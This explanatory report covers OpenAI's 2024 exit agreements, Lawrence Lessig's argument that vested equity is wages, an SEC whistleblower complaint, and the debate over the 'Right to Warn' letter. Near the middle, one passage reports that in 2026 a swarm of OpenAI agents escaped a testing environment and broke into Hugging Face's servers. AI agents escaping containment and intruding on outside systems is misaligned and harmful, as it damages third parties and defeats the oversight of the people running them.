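# Lawrence Lessig on OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and equity clawback threats

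## What OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, and how Lessig became involved

Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard Law School professor best known for his work on copyright and the internet and for founding Creative Commons. In 2024 he represented former OpenAI employees without charge. OpenAI had been telling people who left that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Lessig argued that California law treats such equity as wages, which an employer cannot withhold to keep people silent. He also argued that people inside AI companies need protection when they warn of grave dangers, even when nobody has broken a law.

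People often confuse confidentiality agreements with non-disparagement clauses. A confidentiality agreement, which technology workers usually sign when they join a company, is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company at all, even with true statements or opinions based entirely on public information. Someone who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can still call a former employer reckless on the basis of newspaper reports, but a non-disparagement clause would prohibit this.

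Technology companies commonly give staff equity, a stake in the company, on top of salary, and employees earn it over time. In *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, Patrick McKenzie describes a common schedule in which employees earn nothing during the first year, a quarter of the grant on the first anniversary, and the rest monthly over the next three years. Equity earned this way is called vested. McKenzie, who has spent years advising engineers on pay, says people in the industry see vested equity as very close to salary already in their bank account. A clawback, which cancels equity after it has vested, therefore looks to them much like an employer taking money from that account.

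OpenAI gave employees an unusual form of equity called profit participation units, which were claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. Employees treated the units like stock but could not sell them on an open market. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which OpenAI lined up buyers and controlled who could take part. At the company's valuation of about $80 billion, an employee could make millions of dollars from one of these sales.

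### The exit agreement

When employees joined OpenAI, they agreed, mostly without much thought, to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't sign, OpenAI would cancel their units. A general release is ordinarily just a waiver of legal claims. The exit agreement OpenAI gave departing employees contained such a waiver, but it also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, broad terms against interfering with the company, and a duty to keep the agreement secret. Kelsey Piper reported that even acknowledging the secrecy term breached it in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), the first of her two articles on the subject for the news site Vox.

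The clause is a little narrower than most summaries of it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, quotes the clause as barring the employee from making disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A lawyer could argue that this qualifier permits some criticism, but a researcher with millions of dollars at stake probably wouldn't rely on it, since almost any serious criticism of a company's safety record will hurt its reputation.

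A contract normally needs consideration, something of value that each side gives the other. Companies that want a departing employee's silence often offer severance pay for it. Piper told McKenzie that she dislikes this practice but would not have found such an offer remarkable. A well-paid AI researcher can turn down severance and find another job. OpenAI instead used equity that the employee had already earned as consideration. Under its separation letter, which Vox published, anyone who held vested units and wanted to keep them was "required to sign a release of claims agreement" within 60 days.

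In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi summarised the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired. Aschenbrenner said that he lost his job just before his first equity vested, and that the company offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed the exit documents. He refused. The timing may have been harsh, but OpenAI was offering him equity he did not yet own, whereas colleagues with vested units risked losing equity they already owned if they did not sign.

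Piper's second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, shows how the company pressured departing employees. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the letter allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to review them and was told that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. An OpenAI representative told another, who wanted two more weeks, that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

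Most people signed. When one former employee declined and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him instead that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". In practice this was close to the same threat, because units that can never be sold are worth little, though a company that blocks the sale can still truthfully say it has taken nothing away. OpenAI's equity documents allowed both approaches. Under them, departing employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce the holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and it alone decided who could take part in tender offers.

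### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. In a statement of 4 June, which thezvi reprinted, he said the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had both made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

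Kokotajlo put the value of the equity at roughly $1.7 million and was prepared to forfeit all of it, according to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald carried. He had written earlier on LessWrong that the units were hard to value but probably came to at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was commenting in a thread that simeon_c had started, in *simeon_c's Shortform*, by proposing that somebody reimburse Kokotajlo. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, dates the comment to 11 May 2024. The comment spread quickly on X, and Piper's first article followed six days later.

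By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo avoided new obligations, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, as he pointed out in the same thread. He could say publicly that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly, but he could not safely describe the internal evidence that had persuaded him. On Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, he said this made it "tricky" to give details, and the hosts had little success when they pressed him for specific examples.

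Kokotajlo refused to sign, and so, by his own account, did Aschenbrenner. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* names three more former employees (Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger) who either did not sign or never received the agreement. Kokotajlo stood out because he let people know what refusing might cost him. Writers often go too far and call him the only person who refused. Thezvi has written that everyone signed until Kokotajlo came along, and AIWI quotes that line with approval.

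Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his equity, according to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. Accounts differ on whether he ever lost it. AIWI writes of equity he "forfeited", and simeon_c credited Piper's reporting with pushing OpenAI to "give back" his units, which implies the company had taken them. OpenAI maintains that it never cancelled anyone's equity. The dates support OpenAI on this point. If the 60 days ran from a departure in April, they could not have expired before 31 May, and by then OpenAI had publicly promised to leave vested equity alone. Most likely, Kokotajlo believed in good faith that he had given up the equity, but OpenAI had not cancelled it.

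### Altman's apology and what he knew

Piper's first report appeared on Friday 17 May 2024, the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two senior figures in OpenAI's safety work, resigned. Former staff had said almost nothing about the departures, and Piper attributed their silence to the exit agreement. In an interview that AIWI cites, Piper recalled that OpenAI had contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication.

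Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the next day. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

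His claim that no clawback ever took place is consistent with everything Piper reported, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if nearly everyone complies with it.

Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May along with some of the documents, cast doubt on Altman's claim of ignorance. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity on 10 April 2023, and those papers contained the clawback terms. All three signatures on the signature page were his. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago", but he had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement.

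The documents make Altman's claim that he did not know about the terms hard to believe, but they do not quite disprove it. His signature proves that he approved the papers, though he may not have read them closely, since chief executives do sign long documents that their lawyers have drafted. However, the terms were unusual and appeared in several passages, and OpenAI's staff were citing them in emails to departing employees. When Vox asked how the terms could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer. Kwon's position is weaker, because the letter he signed stated the threat in a single sentence.

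Altman at first invited any former employee who was worried about an old agreement to contact him. By the evening of 22 May, OpenAI was promising to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the person leaving, so anyone who had negotiated that protection was still bound. OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed.

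Piper called this a huge step forward but noted that OpenAI had not committed to letting everyone sell. Asked about tender offers, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. The statement addresses people who join a competitor, but not those who refuse to sign or who criticise the company afterwards. It is also uncertain how many people the release affected. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed, and counts five who have publicly confirmed their release.

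### Lessig takes the case

Lessig became involved after the first Vox story. Kokotajlo said on Hard Fork that he accepted Lessig's offer of pro bono services. Other former employees were already contacting Kokotajlo, and he referred those who felt as he did to Lessig. Much of the client list therefore seems to have grown by word of mouth.

Lessig had done similar work when he represented Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents about the harm the company's platform was doing. He told Gazetteer SF that he wanted to help his new clients "assert the freedom that I think they need" to identify risks that nobody was dealing with properly.

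The group still wanted a lawyer after OpenAI's reversal because the company's promises had not reassured them. Lessig said everyone in the group worried about personal liability if they spoke on matters of public importance, but he declined to say how much risk he thought Kokotajlo faced. He hoped OpenAI would resolve the matter itself. Failing that, he was looking at "every legal option", including a lawsuit and new legislation.

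Sources differ on the size of the group. On 4 June, the day the Right to Warn letter appeared, the New York Times story in the NZ Herald described a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees and had retained Lessig. In mid-June Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he was representing 15 former employees, five more than when he had written about the case for CNN the week before. The two counts may not be directly comparable, since the newspaper was describing a campaign that included current employees and Lessig was counting clients.

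## Lessig's argument that earned equity cannot be withheld to buy silence

In June 2024 Lessig told Gazetteer SF that Kokotajlo was free to talk. His reason came from employment law. People who leave a job take their wages with them, he said, and a company can't tell them that "the only way we're going to give your wages" is for them to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He thought this "pretty clear" and expected OpenAI to get around to clarifying it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

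1. Under California law, vested equity counts as wages.
2. An employer may not make payment of earned wages depend on a new promise from the employee.
3. OpenAI's exit agreement did exactly that.
4. So the threat to cancel equity was void, and Kokotajlo could criticise the company without forfeiting his units.

Within a week of Vox's first report, OpenAI promised to drop the clause, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Lessig's argument therefore has to be judged by statutes and by cases about other companies. These support him well on what employers may demand in return for wages, but much less clearly on whether OpenAI's units were wages.

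### What an employer may demand in return for wages

Section 206.5 of the California Labor Code (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 206.5*, 2023) forbids an employer to require "a release of a claim or right on account of wages due" before paying those wages. Any release obtained this way is void, and demanding one is a misdemeanour. Other sections require an employer to pay earned wages immediately on dismissal, or within 72 hours if the employee quits. The California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc* (2009) confirms that employer and employee cannot contract out of these rules, even voluntarily.

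Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide to California employment rules by a law firm that represents employers, describes companies that fold a bonus or deferred pay into a settlement to gain leverage over a departing employee, and warns that this "can backfire in California".

OpenAI's separation letter looks like a clear case on the release of claims, because it told people to sign one to keep their vested units. OpenAI put the release in the same document as a non-disparagement clause, which is not a release of claims. A court that struck down the release would still have had to decide whether that clause was also invalid. The 72-hour rule may have given Lessig a stronger argument, since an employer who must pay within three days has no obvious right to attach conditions.

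Section 206.5 also has an exception for wages that are genuinely in dispute. In *Chindarah v. Pick Up Stix, Inc.* (2009), the California Court of Appeal upheld releases that a restaurant company had obtained from workers who claimed unpaid overtime, because the two sides disagreed about whether it owed them anything. OpenAI could have argued that the status of its units was just as open to dispute. The comparison is weak, though, because OpenAI routinely sent its demand to departing employees, and nobody was disputing whether their units had vested.

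### Whether OpenAI's units were wages

The Labor Code defines wages as "all amounts for labor performed by employees of every description", however the employer calculates them. Courts have had to decide which kinds of equity count as "amounts".

Courts applying California law have held that stock options are not wages. In *International Business Machines Corp. v. Bajorek* (1999), IBM wanted to recover the profit an employee had made on his options, because he had gone to work for an alleged competitor within six months of exercising them. He argued that California forbids employers to take back wages. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, answered that options "are not money at all". They are rights to buy shares at a set price, and nobody can calculate in advance what they will be worth. The California Court of Appeal adopted the same reasoning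 in *Shah v. Skillz Inc* on 8 April 2024. Gautam Shah had lost his vested options when Skillz, a mobile gaming company, dismissed him, and the court held that they were not wages.

Gazetteer SF paraphrased Lessig as saying that "vested options" are treated as wages. Taken literally, that contradicted a published ruling from two months earlier. But OpenAI's units were not options, so the error, which may have been the reporter's, doesn't defeat the argument.

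Restricted stock is a better precedent for Lessig. Citigroup let the stockbroker David Schachter take part of his pay in discounted shares, which he would forfeit if he resigned within two years. The California Supreme Court agreed that these shares were wages, and it listed bonuses and profit-sharing plans as wages too. In *Shah* the California Court of Appeal treated this as dicta, a remark not needed to decide the case, and noted that Citigroup had never disputed the point. It also said options differ from restricted shares because restricted shares have a value that can be determined and the employee receives them immediately.

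A profit participation unit fits neither case exactly. Someone with vested units already held a claim on profits, not a right to buy one later, and the Ninth Circuit had contrasted options with profit sharing, which it called "ordinarily an ascertainable amount". But OpenAI had no profits to share. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought holders would probably never receive a payment. He also quoted a CNBC report in which former employees said they had to send the tax authorities a document with every grant, putting its fair market value at $0. OpenAI's lawyers could have used that to argue that the units had no ascertainable value. Lessig could have answered that investors were paying real prices for the units in tender offers, and that OpenAI's documents let it redeem a former employee's units for cash at "Fair Market Value", which is possible only if their value can be determined.

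The units seem closer to restricted stock than to options, but a judge could reasonably have disagreed. (A federal court has since held that Apple could leave restricted stock units out of its overtime calculations, as Allderdice, Blakely and colleagues (2026) report, but that case concerns federal overtime law and is on appeal.)

OpenAI had another possible defence even if the units were wages. Schachter lost his case because incentive pay is earned only when the employee meets the plan's conditions, and he had left before his two years were up. OpenAI's employees had agreed on joining to sign a general release when they left, so the company could have argued that signing was a final condition of earning the units. That seems to conflict with its own letter, in which it described the units as "vested". Also, the condition Schachter failed to meet was continued work, which incentive pay is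 meant to encourage. If a signature could count as a condition of earning pay, any employer could avoid section 206.5 by writing the release into its bonus plan.

California law might not have applied. Bajorek's option agreements specified New York law, and the Ninth Circuit enforced that choice partly because the options were not wages and so fell outside California's wage rules. If OpenAI's equity documents named another state's law, whether that law governed the units could also have depended on whether they were wages.

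### The alternative argument from contract law

An employee whose equity does not count as wages can still sue for breach of contract. Shah did, and the Court of Appeal ordered judgment in his favour for $6,694,000. Because he lost the argument that his equity was wages, he could not seek punitive damages or lawyers' fees.

In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a lawyer used contract law to reach much the same conclusion as Lessig. An employer can usually impose new terms on people who want to keep their jobs, because it could dismiss them anyway. But vested units already belong to the employee, so new terms on them require a new benefit in return. People had agreed when they joined to sign a "general release", but the lawyer doubted that this committed them to lifelong silence. The lawyer, who was not licensed in California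 and had not seen the contracts, noted that OpenAI might still win if the paperwork people signed on joining defined "general release" unusually broadly, or if the company offered something small in exchange, such as its own promise not to disparage the employee.

The contract argument mostly helps people who have not signed. According to the post, those who had left and signed "might be screwed". Section 206.5, by contrast, voids an unlawful release even after the employee has signed it, so Lessig's argument mattered most to the former employees who had signed. For Kokotajlo, who had not, the law would have determined only whether he could lose the money for refusing.

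### Why a void threat can still silence people

To illustrate with invented odds, suppose an employee has $1.7 million in vested units and is 80% sure that a court would side with her if OpenAI cancelled them. If she refuses to sign, she has a 20% chance of losing them all, which is an expected loss of $340,000 before legal costs. Signing costs her no money, so she will sign unless she values her freedom to criticise the company at more than $340,000. If the units are most of what her family owns, she may want to be far more than 80% sure of winning before she refuses.

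Legal costs and delay make refusal even harder. Skillz dismissed Shah in January 2018, and he sued in May 2019. Although a jury sided with him, the appeal court did not rule until April 2024, six years after his dismissal.

Lessig told Gazetteer SF that his clients still feared liability, even though a well-known lawyer had assured the press that they were free to talk and Altman had publicly promised not to touch vested equity.

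A former employee could also have reasons other than money to stay silent. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, a group that tests AI models, had signed the exit agreement. In a comment that thezvi reprinted, she said she wanted a reputation for keeping to what she signed, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She also said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and that later legal advice had persuaded her the agreement was probably unenforceable. For someone like Barnes, a ruling that the non-disparagement clause was void would have removed only part of the reason for holding back. She thought confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power over researchers did more to suppress criticism than the clause did.

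In his CNN opinion piece, Lessig called OpenAI's conduct a "legal blunder" and argued that Altman's apology and the restoration of Kokotajlo's equity had reduced attention to it. thezvi didn't think it was a blunder, and he thought people still remembered the affair but had moved on to other news after a few days, as usual. He didn't explain why it wasn't a blunder, but one plausible reason is that the terms kept most former employees quiet for years, and OpenAI gave them up only when the press found out. "Blunder" is a poor description of that policy, though it is a fair word for the legal drafting if the equity units were wages, since the company would then have been putting an unlawful demand in writing.

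### What the release emails undid

OpenAI's emails to former employees varied in wording, as several accounts collected by thezvi show. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, quoted a version stating that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017 and held no equity, received one that released him outright from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". Only the second version gives up OpenAI's right to sue. Under the first, the company could still change its mind and sue, though it would have to explain the email in court. Barnes also noticed that her original agreement allowed changes only in a document that both sides had signed, and an email from OpenAI did not meet that requirement.

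Some of the releases also left in place the duty to keep the agreement secret. Schlatter wanted to announce that OpenAI had freed him, then realised that he was still forbidden to acknowledge that the clause had ever existed. He asked the company's human resources staff for permission, and they gave it. Saunders's release covered the whole agreement, so presumably the secrecy duty too. Others may have read their emails as cautiously as Schlatter did and said nothing.

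This makes the small number of public confirmations poor evidence of how many people OpenAI released. Piper had better evidence. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would explain why OpenAI would release only them. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. Those who had signed earlier did not reliably get an email but could get a release by asking. Her sample was small and people chose to talk to her, but if OpenAI had released only some people, someone left out would probably have complained to her, because she broke the story.

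Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, says OpenAI also withdrew a separate threat. Its paperwork for new employees had let it take vested equity from anyone it dismissed for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. Shah lost his options under a similar term after he forwarded a confidential report to his personal email.

None of this gave former employees control over selling their units. CNBC found that in at least two tender offers they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. This did not contradict OpenAI's assurance to Vox that former staff had always sold at the same price, which covered the price but not the amount. In June 2024 the company told employees it had changed its policy so that current and former staff could take part equally. Fortune (2024) noted that earlier offers had penalised people who joined competitors.

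Later sales suggest that OpenAI kept its word, at least broadly. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported that former employees were among the planned sellers. But equal access is a company policy that OpenAI could change. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but was still private when CTech reported on OpenAI's latest tender offer, so people who wanted to sell still depended on sales that OpenAI arranged.

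### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

A different group of lawyers and whistleblowers challenged OpenAI's agreements without relying on wage law. They filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2024 and followed it with a seven-page letter in July. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) named Stephen Kohn, not Lessig, as a lawyer representing the whistleblowers.

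They argued that OpenAI had obstructed reports to the government. Federal law protects people who report securities violations to the SEC and can entitle them to a reward. The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive that reward and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and that the non-disparagement clauses contained no exception for reports to the SEC. On this theory, the agreements themselves broke the rules, whether or not a profit participation unit is a wage and whether or not OpenAI ever cancelled one. The theory is narrower than Lessig's because it protects someone who goes to a regulator but would not have helped a former employee who wanted to criticise OpenAI in a newspaper.

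The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make it tell past and current staff about their right to report violations confidentially. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

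## Lessig's argument for a right to warn about dangers that are not illegal

When OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement clauses in May 2024, its confidentiality agreements stayed in force. Legal protection for anyone who revealed what they had seen inside the company depended mostly on whether OpenAI had done something illegal.

Lessig argued for a right to warn, a freedom to raise concerns about serious risks without retaliation even if nobody has broken the law. Suppose a former employee of an AI company wants to tell the public that managers skipped an internal safety test, which no law required. Dropping the non-disparagement clause would free the employee to publish an article calling the company's safety report careless. Whistleblower protection would help if the employee wanted to tell a regulator that executives lied to investors. Neither would help the employee warn the public about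 the skipped test.

### The limits of whistleblower protection

California's main whistleblower protection is section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which stops employers from punishing workers who report a breach of any law or regulation, either to the government or within the company. It does not cover workers who disclose a serious danger to the public that breaks no law, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

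Federal whistleblower protections come from separate statutes covering areas such as tax evasion, money laundering and foreign bribery, as Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) explains. The United States has no general law regulating technology companies, so an employee of an AI company has to fit a safety concern into one of these categories to be protected. Frances Haugen, Lessig's earlier client, did so by claiming that Facebook had misled investors. Helen Toner, who quit OpenAI's board in November 2023, said potential whistleblowers don't want to "take a guess" at whether a problem is financial enough for the SEC to protect them.

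Federal employees already have something close to a right to warn. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. But the Act does not apply to private companies, and most states, with New York an exception, protect only reports of lawbreaking. Lessig was therefore asking for a protection that federal employees already have, although federal agencies, unlike AI companies, have no commercial rivals that could profit from a leak.

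### Lessig's argument

Lessig thinks employees can see dangers that outsiders can't. In a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, he called them "an important line of safety defence" and said that if they could not speak without retribution, "that channel's going to be shut down". He said traditional whistleblower protections typically apply to illegal activity, but AI employees also need to be able to discuss risks and potential harms. Few laws regulate those harms, so employees who warn about them have little protection.

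Lessig made a similar case in a CNN opinion piece that June. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he argued there that AI risks could be catastrophic, and that employees have a right to report illegal conduct but not conduct that is unsafe yet legal. Lessig also discussed the need for a right to warn, and its possible scope, with host Kevin Frazier on a Lawfare podcast, *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (2024).

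AIWI reports that Lessig compared the right to warn to having fire alarms in schools. A pupil who smells smoke can set off the alarm without first proving that there is a fire, and schools accept some false alarms. However, while a teacher can quickly check whether a building is burning, outsiders may have no way to check a warning about an unreleased AI model. Such a warning may also contain confidential information, which a fire alarm does not.

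Events in 2026 partly support Lessig's claim about what employees can see. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) write that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept quiet for weeks about at least one other incident, until outside investigators found it. Outsiders did find out, but only after the agents had escaped. An employee who noticed the weakness beforehand could have warned people sooner, though Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee even for telling the government.

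Mowshowitz saw the gap as a reason for better regulation. If legislators make an unsafe practice illegal, employees can report it under existing whistleblower law, even if the rule is otherwise hard to enforce. This works for dangers that legislators can describe in advance, but employees would still need a right to warn about anything the rules miss, which is likely to be a lot when the technology changes this quickly.

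Neither approach would remove every reason people stay silent. Beth Barnes, the METR founder who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, said researchers also hold back because they want to be neutral experts rather than advocates.

### The letter's four principles

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Neel Nanda, who was still at Google DeepMind, said he had nothing particular to warn about and had signed partly to show that the letter was about all the leading companies.

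The signatories wrote that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They asked the companies to accept four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, explained what kind of information each principle covers. He distinguished trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions.

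| Principle | What the company would promise | Information covered, according to Saunders |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | To make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and not to interfere with vested equity in retaliation | Public information and personal opinions |
| Anonymous reporting | To provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to a concern |
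| Open discussion | To let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
| Last resort | Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to a concern |

OpenAI's promises in May already met most of the criticism principle. The other three principles deal with confidential information, which those promises did not address.

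The signatories asked companies for voluntary commitments, not for legislation. Saunders called them "principles, not laws" that pointed to where the group wanted both laws and company policies to go. A company can adopt a commitment without waiting for a legislature, but it can also abandon it. The request is in some tension with the signatories' statement that they did not trust all AI companies to share information voluntarily. Saunders's answer was that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly keeping to the principles. That seems plausible for a rule against non-disparagement clauses, but less so for a rule against retaliation, because a company can give another reason for firing someone.

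Lessig called for both voluntary pledges and legal action at different times. In the CNN piece, according to Mowshowitz, he called on OpenAI and other companies to adopt the letter's pledge. A week later, he told Gazetteer SF that he was also considering legislation and a lawsuit. By August he was defending SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), an article for The Nation. In November he told Bloomberg Tax that it was naïve to think AI companies could police themselves, and said, "We need regulation." Pledges and law are compatible, but by the autumn he was putting much more weight on law.

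### Achiam's objection and the replies

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that some form of whistleblower protection has to exist, but he told the letter's signatories that they were making a serious error. In posts that thezvi reprinted, he objected that the letter's policy would give safety researchers "carte blanche" to decide what to disclose and when. He wrote that leaks from a leading AI company could be "outright dangerous", even if they were well intentioned.

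Achiam also thought the letter would damage trust inside the companies. By his account, their leaders had long let staff talk publicly about catastrophic risk as long as they shared no confidential information. If safety researchers reserved the right to share it, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The public might then hear about a few more dangers, but safety staff would lose the chance to prevent others. Achiam would have preferred a principle that covered only discussions of risk without confidential material. That principle would protect an employee who wrote about a published safety report but not one who disclosed that a test had been skipped.

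Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is good evidence that product teams will include someone who may object internally. It is weaker evidence that they will include someone who may go to the press afterwards, and Achiam was worried about both.

Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, had a stronger reply. He argued that AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and that outsiders can't tell whether the companies keep them. He praised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, but feared that the teams carrying it out might not get enough time to do it properly. An employee who saw this happen might have nobody to tell except the company, and could be fired and sued for telling anyone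 else. Employees could often report a broken commitment without revealing much technical detail, and outsiders could compare the report with the published policy. Hilton's argument therefore supports a narrower right than the one Achiam attacked.

Mowshowitz took a position between them. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial and that the last-resort principle went too far, though he did not accept that it gave staff carte blanche. He doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He thought it was reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blackball people who sound the alarm. Beyond that, he thought an employee who faced a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences. The prospect of those consequences would discourage careless leaks, but also justified ones. Most of Kokotajlo's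 colleagues had signed the exit agreement, and going public with confidential information could have far worse consequences for an employee than refusing to sign.

Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, argued that the last-resort principle was meant to make companies build a reporting process that works. Under the letter's terms, once an adequate process exists, employees must try it before going public. But the signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate.

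OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the New York Times that employees already had "avenues" for raising concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. AIWI dates the hotline to April 2024, two months before the letter. OpenAI could have argued that the hotline was an adequate process, and the signatories could have answered that they had asked for a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation. Saunders's example of a bad process was a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and keep the matter quiet.

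Leopold Aschenbrenner's account suggests that going to the board could be risky too. He said he had shared a memo about weak security with OpenAI's directors, and that when the company fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned. OpenAI's main official reason for firing him was that he had leaked information. Mowshowitz, who summarised the account, noted that it was only Aschenbrenner's side.

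At the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers and defended the decision in terms much like Achiam's, saying they had broken "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't judge who is right. But Achiam's single condition protects staff only if they know what counts as breaking it, and these three say they believed they were doing their jobs.

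### Three kinds of disclosure

A former employee who criticises a company using published facts needs only the criticism principle, and Achiam did not object to that kind of speech. Current employees are less secure, because a company can drop non-disparagement clauses from its exit paperwork and still fire someone for an embarrassing article. Saunders wanted the open-discussion principle to prevent this. One of his examples of bad conduct is a company firing an employee for a paper that criticises the AI industry using only public information. Such criticism may not persuade many people, though. Kokotajlo said on Hard Fork that nobody needs OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers, and co-host Casey Newton told him that his warnings were not connecting with ordinary people who used ChatGPT.

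Kokotajlo did make one specific allegation from inside the company. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests. When the story came out in June 2024, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that a predecessor to the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

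If Kokotajlo was right, Microsoft had bypassed a safeguard that the two companies had set up. That was probably not illegal, so Section 1102.5 would not have helped an employee who reported it. The open-discussion principle would have, since the allegation revealed almost nothing about how the model worked. But the allegation was second-hand, and the letter does not set out how much evidence an employee needs before going public. Under a process that reached an independent organisation, someone with access to the board's records could have checked whether the board had approved the tests.

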